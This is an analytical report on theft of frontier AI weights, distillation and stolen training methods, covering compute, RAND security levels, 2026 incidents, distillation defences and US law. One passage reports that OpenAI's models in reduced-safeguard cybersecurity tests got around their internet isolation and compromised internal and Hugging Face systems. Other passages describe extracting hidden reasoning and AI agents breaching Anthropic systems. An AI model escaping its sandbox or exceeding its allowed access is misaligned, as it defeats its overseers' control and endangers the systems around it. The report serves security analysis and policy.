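The kind of chip matters as well as the number. In June 2026, David Feith's testimony cited Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei was likely to produce computing power equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 NVIDIA B300s that year, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest. A stolen American model would also need new low-level software to run well on Huawei's chips, but the model could help write it. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-2 does much of this work for DeepCent. Chinese researchers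 are already working on the task with AscendGYM, a benchmark for using AI to write faster programs for Huawei's chips, which Clark describes in the newsletter Import AI.

Chinese companies get much of their computing power from American chips, and 80,000 Hours says the biggest channel is renting them abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Keeping stolen weights in a rented data centre would be risky, because the owner depends on NVIDIA for supplies and could face questions from Washington about what its customers run. The American government could also close the channel, which would leave the thief with the weights but without the rented chips.

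A determined government could give the holder of a stolen model more computing power than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and most of the rest was also outside the leading AI companies. If Chinese chips are spread as widely, Beijing could gather more of them. In the scenario, Beijing has China's AI companies pool their computing power and sends most new chips to DeepCent's site, but about half of the country's supply stays in use elsewhere in the economy, notably for recommendation algorithms. Concentrating chips this way would be expensive and hard to hide, and it makes sense only for a model that is worth the disruption.

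### Who supplies the computing

In distillation, the victim's machines generate the training data. CNAS argues that this frees Chinese developers' limited computing power for other uses. The saving is real, but a rough calculation suggests it is small for ordinary answers.

At the lower end of Lambert's assumptions, Alibaba's recorded exchanges total about 1.5 trillion tokens. If the teacher used 208 billion operations per token, as K3 does, generating them would take about 3 × 10^23 operations. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, and might run at a tenth of that while generating text. At that rate, the job would take about 36,000 chip-days, or under two days on the 26,500 chips in the earlier example.

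Running research agents on those chips for a year would take 9.7 million chip-days, about 270 times as much. So whose chips run the model matters little to a distiller, compared with access to a better model, but it matters a great deal to a company that wants an AI workforce. A rival that rents its agents spends money and keeps its chips for experiments, while one that steals the weights has to run the agents on its own chips, its scarcest resource. The renter may not pay full price, since the agencies report that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

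For a rival with money, few chips and reliable access, renting could therefore be better than theft even if the stolen model were somewhat better. With the illustrative figures above, a rented model that does half the work at eight times human speed gives a multiplier of 1.78, about 2% less than the stolen model's 1.82. If running the stolen model took a quarter of the chips away from experiments, the rival would almost certainly lose more than that 2%.

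### Whether a stolen researcher would erase the lead

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that the theft of a "superhuman automated researcher", a model that does not exist yet, would erase America's advantage at the worst possible moment. American companies often say they need to stay ahead of China so that they can slow down later and make their models safe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Harjas reasons that if China has the same model, that lead is gone, so it makes no sense to build such a model before companies can protect it from a state.

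Stealing the weights would erase an American company's lead in models on the day of the theft, but it wouldn't give the thief any more chips, so the lead could return. Suppose the two sides start level after the theft, and the American company then progresses twice as fast because it has more computing power. After six months, the thief would be three months behind. If the gap was nine months before the theft, it would take 18 months to return to that size.

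It fairly describes the period Harjas cares about. If the American company halved its pace in those 18 months to work on safety, the two would advance together and no lead would build up. A company that had counted on nine months of slack would have none just when its models became hardest to control. This assumes the stolen model can do nearly all the research. The models of 2026 can't, so if one were stolen, the leader would lose its head start in one generation of models and the thief would gain a modest increase in speed.

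ChinaTalk argues that longer delays before American companies release their models would probably preserve the American lead, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. Such delays would hold back a rival that relies on distillation, but one that had stolen an automated researcher could keep improving its models without waiting for the next American release, as fast as its chips allowed.

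## Whether training methods and code are worth more than the weights

Stealing weights and distilling outputs both copy a finished model. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that protecting training methods, which he called algorithmic secrets, was "arguably even more important right now" than protecting weights.

Aschenbrenner's reasoning was partly about timing. The weights that would matter most did not exist yet, but companies were already working out how to train them. A thief could use stolen methods in every later training run, whereas a stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon fall behind. Aschenbrenner was thinking especially of ways past the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of useful human text. If American companies found a way past it and kept it secret, Chinese companies could not get past it just by adding chips.

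Aschenbrenner uses an example from nuclear physics to show how much one small secret can matter. In 1940, Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish them. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published result to check against. The German project chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner calls a decisive wrong path.

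### How a better method multiplies a rival's chips

Researchers usually measure a training method by how much computing power it saves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses this definition:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a method makes training three times as efficient, a company with 100,000 chips can train a model that would have needed 300,000 chips before. The same gain applies to any chips it buys later. With stolen weights, extra chips let the thief run more copies of the model, but each copy is only as good as the model was when it was stolen.

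Aschenbrenner expected American companies to get years ahead in methods if they could keep those methods secret, a lead that would help them as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. By comparison, he guessed that export controls on chips had raised Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold.

But stealing methods doesn't remove the leader's advantage in chips. Suppose the leader has ten times as many chips as the rival and methods three times as efficient, so its effective compute is 30 times the rival's. If the rival steals all the methods, the ratio falls to 10, which is the gap in chips. Epoch AI likewise argues that a tenfold gap in computing stays tenfold after any improvement that both sides can use.

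### How fast methods improve

The value of stolen methods depends on how far ahead of the rival's own they are, and so on how fast methods improve. The best-known estimate, based on 231 language models, is that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper from October, still uses this estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or gains of 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of two to six times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about four times in 2025.

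Newer estimates are often higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about nine times a year among the models with the best methods, with a range of 3 to 40. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was ten times a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, about 60 times a year, is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It measures how fast the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached falls. The lowest, in Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is 1.6 times a year when the training data and model size stay fixed.

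The last column of the table shows what six months of progress would be worth to a rival that stole it, calculated as the square root of the yearly gain.

| Estimate | Gain in a year | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| MIRI, catching up | 60 times | 7.7 times |

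Six months of secret advances in training methods and code might help a rival as much as having 30% more chips, or nearly eight times as many. Researchers can't narrow this range much because companies rarely publish how much computing they used and the estimates measure different things.

Distillation also inflates some of the figures. Training a model on a larger model's answers takes less computing, but the usual count leaves out the computing used to train the larger model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the computing.

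Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain in training efficiency comes from better data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold each year, the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. The two models' architectures don't look different enough to explain that. If better data is the main cause, the most valuable part of the recipe may not be the easiest to steal, because an engineer can remember an idea but not trillions of tokens of cleaned text.

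Distillation also copies some of the training recipe, because a teacher model's answers are good training data. Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that distillation extracts trade secrets from American companies (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). That is true in a limited sense, because the rival gets text that reflects the developer's work on data but doesn't learn how the developer did that work.

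Some methods also help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. A modern Transformer was about six times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives more than 20,000 times, though the largest experiments used only about 10^18. If the extrapolation is roughly right, a rival with few chips gains less from the leader's methods than the leader does. The switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the measured progress, on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and training text accounts for most of the rest. Google's researchers published both, so the most valuable methods of that period were never secret.

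### Whether the leaders have a secret recipe

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses the results of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of computing power, methods shared by all developers, and advantages specific to one developer. At the frontier, computing power explained 80% to 90% of performance. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

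Even within one company, efficiency varied more than fortyfold between models, so a company's recipe probably varies from model to model. Mertens and colleagues also count good datasets and teacher models among a developer's advantages, so some of the "secret sauce" may be distillation. Their main test was MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice academic questions. Their data end just as reinforcement learning was becoming central to training, so secrets could matter more now.

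More recent results don't suggest that American methods are 10 to 100 times better, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also improve three- to tenfold a year, effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year. At that rate, the average seven-month Chinese lag that Epoch AI found amounts to a gap of about 5 to 10 times in effective compute, which includes the American advantage in chips as well as any advantage in methods.

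Individual models fit this pattern too. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though Epoch's figure for GPT-5 is speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot could hardly have done that with methods years out of date, even if distillation helped.

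Aschenbrenner could answer that the secrets leaked, as he predicted. Leaks, distillation and good Chinese research would all fit the evidence. Whatever the cause, a Chinese company that stole an American recipe in 2026 would probably gain much less than he expected.

### Why RAND concentrates on the weights

If computing explains most of a frontier model's performance, that is a reason to value the weights, which are the product of that computing. A rival that steals only the methods still has to pay for a training run and wait for it to finish. Epoch AI assumes this takes three months, during which the leader moves further ahead.

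RAND gives a similar first reason for concentrating on weights, which is that one file combines the results of the developer's chips, data and methods. Anyone who wants to reproduce the model needs all three, while a thief with the file can use it almost at once, given the architecture and enough chips to run it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

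RAND's second reason is that weights are more practical to protect. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many of the staff need to know it. Developers often collect training data from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell to others. This is a good reason to protect the weights first, but it doesn't show that they are worth more than the methods.

Methods also spread without any break-in. Companies publish some of them, and researchers gossip and change jobs. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance had emailed practically everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior positions. A competitor can also work out a method once it knows the method exists.

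Stealing a method that would have leaked within six months gives the thief at most a six-month head start. A company that knows about a method also has to make it work. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying other companies' ideas evidently hasn't spared them most of the research.

### How quickly a stolen model ages

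Stolen weights go out of date because developers replace their models every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 in between. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2. Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot published three days before GPT-5.5 came out, scores 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but a thief who copied GPT-5 on its release day would have had a model no better than a free one within nine months.

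Distillation can keep up with new releases. Anthropic says MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. The new Claude's answers could therefore still have gone into that model. Saved answers go out of date, like stolen weights, but a distiller with steady access can replace them cheaply. A thief has to break in again for every new model, probably against better security.

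How long a stolen model helps a rival depends on how fast the rival progresses afterwards. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and a rival draws level by stealing its best internal model. If the rival then progresses at a fraction v of the leader's speed, it will be (1 − v) × t months behind after t months, and the leader will regain its six-month lead after 6 / (1 − v) months.

| What the rival does with the stolen model | v | Months behind after six months | Six-month lead returns after |
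|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it without improving it | 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| Improves it at half the leader's speed | 0.5 | 3 | 12 months |
| Does the same, but the model makes its research 20% faster | 0.6 | 2.4 | 15 months |
| Does the same, but the model makes its research twice as fast | 1 | 0 | Never |

In the first case, the thief gains six months at most. If another company stays four months behind the leader by distilling each release, it will overtake the thief after four months. The thief in the second case does better, but it no longer has a leader to copy and must find its own improvements. The leader's methods would help it most at this point, but the weights don't contain them.

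The last case is the exception to the ageing argument. A stolen model that is good enough at research helps to produce its own replacement, so it matters much less that the original goes out of date. By the earlier calculation, a model would have to do nearly 90% of the work to double the rival's research speed. The leader could still regain its lead if its next model sped up its own research too, or if the rival ran short of chips.

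Aschenbrenner makes the same exception. He worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher's weights just before AI research accelerates sharply. Like Harjas, he thinks this would erase even a large American lead over China. The stolen model could also rediscover many of its developer's methods. His ranking of methods above weights therefore applies only until models can do most AI research themselves.

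### What open-weight models show

Open-weight models offer a partial test of how much weights alone are worth, since anyone can download one that is only months behind the frontier. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the leading closed models, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Other estimates of the lag are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cyber skills in October and about seven months in a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The post *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from November, predicts that Chinese models will fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricts chip rentals and American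 companies make distillation harder.

Open-weight models are very capable even when they are nine months behind the frontier, yet few of the people and companies that download them have become frontier developers. The leading models on Epoch AI's index have remained American, although the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Leaks did not change this either, although RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

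Weights alone are not enough to make their holder a frontier developer. Most downloaders lack the chips for a large training run, the staff to plan one and the training methods. Having the methods isn't enough either. Zhipu has its own weights, methods and researchers, but Tom's Hardware reported that the company delayed new models in late 2026 because it could get fewer advanced chips.

Open-weight models are a weak test of the research argument, though. Most people who download one want to use it and never try to build a successor. A published model also gives no company an advantage over others that download it. And it is by definition behind the frontier, so a company using it to do research has a weaker model than the leader does.

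The theft that matters most would differ in all these ways. The thief would be a company or state that already had chips, staff and a working training method, and the stolen model would be better than anything its competitors could download or rent. If that model could also do most of the work of AI research, the experience of people who download models today would be a poor guide to what happened next. No published model has been good enough at research to test this.

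### Whether the weights could contain the recipe

The choice between methods and weights would matter less if a stolen model could explain how its developer trained it. This could happen if the developer had trained the model on internal documents or, as Banerjee adds, let it keep learning from its work inside the company. Companies have a reason to do either, because it would make the model a better assistant for their own researchers.

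Banerjee offers no evidence that any company has done this. The commenter who doubts it points out that current models don't reveal all the methods behind them. That is weaker evidence about internal models than about released ones, because a developer has a strong reason to keep its secrets out of a model the public can question.

A weights file of several terabytes has plenty of room for a company's training code and research notes, but extracting them would be harder. Language models reproduce text much more reliably if it appeared many times in their training data, and they also generate plausible but false details. The thief would have to run experiments to check any training recipe extracted from the model.

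A model trained on a description of a method may still be unable to reproduce it. In Epoch AI's test, neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 fully rebuilt SDPO, although both had probably been trained on the paper. So a stolen model trained on its developer's documents might give the thief useful hints but not complete working instructions. But the test covered only two models and one public paper, and a developer that wanted to teach a model its methods could train it on far more material about them.

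A developer can also keep its documents out of the weights by adding them to the prompt when the model needs them. Someone who stole only the weights would then get none of the documents, but Banerjee notes that a thief inside the network would probably take many of the methods too.

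## How exposed weights and outputs are, and how well each can be protected

A company deciding what to protect has to consider how likely each loss is and how much damage it would do. The usual measure is expected loss, which is the chance of the loss in a year multiplied by the damage. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | How often | Damage each time | Expected loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
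| Theft of the weights | 2% chance a year | $20 billion | $400 million |
| Distillation campaign | 10 a year | $60 million | $600 million |

One theft would do as much damage as 333 campaigns, but the campaigns cost this developer more in an average year. If the model becomes so good at AI research that its theft would do $100 billion of damage, the expected loss from theft rises to $2 billion with the same chance of theft, which is more than the expected loss from campaigns.

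The developer also has to consider how much of each loss its money can prevent. If $50 million of extra security halved the table's chance of weight theft, it would save an average of $200 million a year. If the same $50 million stopped a fifth of the distillation campaigns, it would save $120 million. The developer should then spend the money on protecting the weights, although it loses more to distillation. An average also doesn't count a loss more heavily when the company might never recover from it, and it leaves out the harm to everyone else if a hostile state got a dangerous model.

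Nobody has reliable figures for any entry in such a table. There is better evidence on how strong the defences are.

### RAND's five levels

RAND (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from tricking an employee to a military takeover. The chance of success depends heavily on the attacker. RAND estimated that an amateur has an under 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable states have an over 80% chance. It therefore grades a company's defences by the attackers they should stop.

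| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers at the highest security level as having expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. The standard is also meant to preserve productivity, since researchers have to keep working inside the defences.

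RAND's recommendations in 2024 included keeping every copy of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access the weights, and using confidential computing, which protects data even while chips are processing it. Hardly any company had fully adopted these measures, but RAND thought all of them were feasible within a year.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) is a more detailed plan. It lists 262 security controls, adapted from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology catalogue, to block 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. A company could introduce the controls in stages over six to 12 months.

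The number of routes explains why the plan needs so many controls. Suppose an attacker could try all 31 and each had an independent 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.98^31 = 47%

If the developer cut each route's chance to 0.2%, the total would fall to 6%. But leaving a single route at 40% would undo almost all of that reduction.

### Where the leading companies stand

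On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, told the newspaper that neither company fully meets SL3 and that SL3 is far below the level needed to stop a state such as China, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*.

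In ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), Anthropic replied that countering advanced state-backed attackers will take more investment and cooperation between government and industry. OpenAI replied that it uses many layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies ProtoThema reports. If the rating is right, the two companies have reached only about the middle of the scale two and a half years after RAND published the scale.

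Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, partly to improve "the security guarding its model weights" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It is also replacing other companies' software with its own.

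The delay is six weeks, or about 1.4 months, and by the earlier estimate a stolen internal model would be about nine months ahead of a Chinese rival's own. If lost lead were the only consideration, the delay would have to cut the chance of theft by about 15 percentage points to be worthwhile. That is a large reduction to expect for one model, but the improvements will protect later models too, and Anthropic is also using the time for alignment work.

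### What intruders reached in 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that the start-up Cathedral had got into some of its sales, human resources and IT systems. Cathedral was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Its staff tried for several days and failed, then its AI agents got in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages, but Anthropic says they did not reach source code or model weights.

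Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and breaking the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious.

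An incident at OpenAI in May also seems not to have reached the weights. Attackers who had compromised a widely used open-source library affected two employees' devices and took a limited set of credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised its production systems or intellectual property, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026).

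On 30 September, a team sweeping OpenAI's offices for surveillance equipment found a hidden recorder in a conference room. The FBI arrested an engineer on the product team, whom OpenAI accuses of planning to plant more. The company has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Entrepreneur's *A Former OpenAI Employee Was Arrested for Bugging a Company Conference Room* reports that the engineer's lawyer says his client will fight the charges.

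A recorder in a meeting room can capture researchers explaining a training method, but not a weights file. Methods can also leak through Slack messages and meeting transcripts. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted environments to protect its methods.

OpenAI's own models caused the incident that went deepest into a company's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and to credentials for several internal systems.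 OpenAI says the models were trying to complete their tests. Still, a company that runs capable agents inside its network has to treat them as possible insider threats, and SL3 is the level at which defences should stop insiders.

### Whether anyone has stolen a closed frontier model

As of early December 2026, no theft of a frontier developer's closed weights has been publicly confirmed. ynet notes that the Financial Times report on security levels contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have taken a model from either company. In the best-known leak, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later.

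The lack of publicly known thefts of weights is weak evidence that theft is unlikely. If three companies each had a 10% chance of having their weights stolen every year, the chance of no thefts in three years would be 0.9^9, or 39%. With a yearly risk of 28%, it would still be about 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the public would hear of every theft. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. A state that used a stolen model privately would have strong reason not to disclose the theft, and a company that discovered it might not want to either.

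### Why answers are harder to protect

A developer can keep its weights on a few isolated systems, but it has to send its model's answers to customers because they are what it sells. An answer that fixes a customer's program can also be used to teach a student model to fix similar programs. The developer can choose its customers more carefully, but a distiller can pose as an ordinary customer.

The large size of a weights file also helps defenders, who can limit how fast data leaves the systems that hold it. At one megabyte per second, copying out a 1.5-terabyte file like Kimi K3's would take more than 17 days. An answer is only a few kilobytes, so a limit low enough to stop one from leaving would make the product useless.

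A developer can withhold the chain of thought, though, and OpenAI has become much better at this. It tested its protections with six automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. OpenAI reports that they recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable.

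A rival would use whichever method worked better, so the relevant fall in the success rate is 60-fold, from 54.0% to 0.9%, rather than 270-fold, from 54.0% to 0.2%. To collect 100,000 pieces of hidden reasoning, a rival would have needed about 185,000 attempts before and would need about 11 million now. Those 11 million attempts are fewer than the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in 2026, but so many failures should be much easier to notice.

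OpenAI's figures cover only the attacks it tried. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* describes a gap that the security company Xint found in August. Protections OpenAI had added that month did not cover the gap, and OpenAI fixed it on 23 October. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports that real distillers had also been manipulating their exchanges with its models since early July to draw out hidden reasoning, without compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations.

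*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* offers a way to make such results comparable. It examines defences that alter a model's answers so that they teach a student model less but remain useful to customers. Its main finding is that whether a defence counts as effective depends on the attacker its designers assumed. It asks researchers to specify the attacker's number of queries, amount of data, and way of interacting with the API.

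Suppose a defence makes each answer half as useful for training. It would badly hurt a rival who could afford only 10,000 answers, but one who could afford a million could buy twice as many to compensate and might lose little besides the extra cost. A developer that reported success against the poorer rival would lead regulators to underestimate the risk from the richer one.

A defence can also work as intended and still protect little. OpenAI's new safeguards hide only the original reasoning, but Javaheri and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, student models trained on rough reconstructions did about as well on harder mathematics problems as those trained on the original. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thinks technology can solve distillation. The test results support this for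 hidden reasoning, but not yet for ordinary answers.

### What the defences cost honest users

The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise American AI companies to monitor accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share what they find with other developers, cloud companies and API resellers. A campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each one.

Sharing information between companies should burden honest users the least, provided they don't pass on customers' private text. OpenAI already sends other developers signs of distillation it detects. It also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

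Altered answers are much riskier for honest users because detectors sometimes flag the wrong accounts. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them belonging to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 21,600 distillers and about 49,900 honest customers, so roughly 70% of the flagged accounts would be honest. A customer who wrongly loses access can complain, but one who gets subtly worse answers may never find out and might act on faulty code or a bad contract analysis. A developer could limit the damage by altering answers only where the evidence is very strong, but would miss more distillers.

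Hiding a model's reasoning also has a drawback for customers. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise agents. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a customer may notice only after the agent has done something destructive. This is a strong objection for customers who run agents on long tasks with little supervision. Developers could partly address it by monitoring the hidden reasoning and warning customers, but customers would have to trust that monitoring.

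These measures do little about resellers that sell their users' conversations as training data. A company that buys these logs never sends the developer a request, so it has no account for the developer to ban. The requests came from people doing real work, so they don't look like a distillation campaign. The users may have typed in confidential code or personal details without knowing that the reseller would sell them. American developers can cut off the resellers they identify, but they can't recall logs already sold.

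### Distillation and the law of theft

American law treats stealing weights and distilling outputs very differently. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Sokhansanj (2026) argues that distillation is not theft of a model, because a distiller doesn't break into the developer's systems or obtain its weights or source code. To call it theft, a court would have to identify intellectual property that the distiller took, and Sokhansanj finds none that fits well.

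- Copyright can protect a developer's code, but distillation doesn't copy the code. The answers generally have no human author, so they aren't the developer's copyrighted property.
- Patents don't fit because imitating a model's answers doesn't, by itself, copy a patented invention.
- Trade-secret law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

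Distillers usually break the developer's terms of service. Sokhansanj argues that this alone can't make distillation theft, since otherwise every breach of a website's terms would be theft. The more promising law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. After the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking terms of service is generally not enough to violate the Act, but using false accounts or someone else's credentials to get back in after a ban might be. On this view, training on the answers is not itself a crime.

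The trade-secret argument has become stronger since July, when Sokhansanj conceded that the case would be different if distillers could get full hidden reasoning but said there was no evidence of that. In September, Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered reasoning that Claude shows only in summary, and OpenAI disclosed the campaign against its own models. A court would still have to decide whether the developer had made reasonable efforts to keep the reasoning secret. Reasonable efforts would probably be harder to show for a developer whose protections failed in more than half of its own tests than for one whose protections nearly always held.

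The White House took a harder line in an April 2026 memorandum by Michael Kratsios. The memorandum, as quoted by Lawfare, accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. According to ASIS International, the government plans to share information about these attempts with American companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Lawfare doubts that this will frighten Chinese developers.

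Kratsios calls legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. He argues that the abilities of models built on unauthorised distillation may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memorandum and Sokhansanj agree that fraudulent access deserves a response, but differ mainly over whether the government should treat the distilled abilities as stolen American property.

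Congress has considered going further. H.R. 8283, which Sokhansanj calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would provide for sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill in April, but it had not become law by July. It will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions would work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation. The larger worry is that a legal definition of distillation as theft would spread from foreign cases into lawsuits between American companies. Developers could then use it against competitors who build legitimate open models, even though those developers themselves learned from public text, open-source software and published research.

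### Copied weights as a trade secret

Stolen weights fit trade-secret law much better. Under the federal statutes, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because other people don't have it. A closed model's weights easily have that kind of value. Reasonable measures don't have to amount to perfect security, so a developer wouldn't automatically lose protection if a state broke in and stole the weights.

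Liability also depends on how the defendant got the secret. The law lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage as improper means, and it expressly allows reverse engineering. Breaking into a network to copy a weights file is clearly improper. Distillation looks more like reverse engineering when done through an honest account, but using thousands of fraudulent accounts involves misrepresentation. Improper means matter only if the distiller obtained a secret, though, so Sokhansanj's objection about ordinary answers still applies even when the accounts are fraudulent.

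A thief who takes weights for a foreign government could also face up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act. These laws are most useful against people within reach of American courts, such as employees. In 2024, Axios notes, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer accused of sharing AI trade secrets with two Chinese companies. The laws are much less useful against a state agency or a company that runs the stolen model on its own chips in China. If the thief publishes the weights, the developer can still sue the thief but will have great difficulty enforcing secrecy against the thousands of people who download them.
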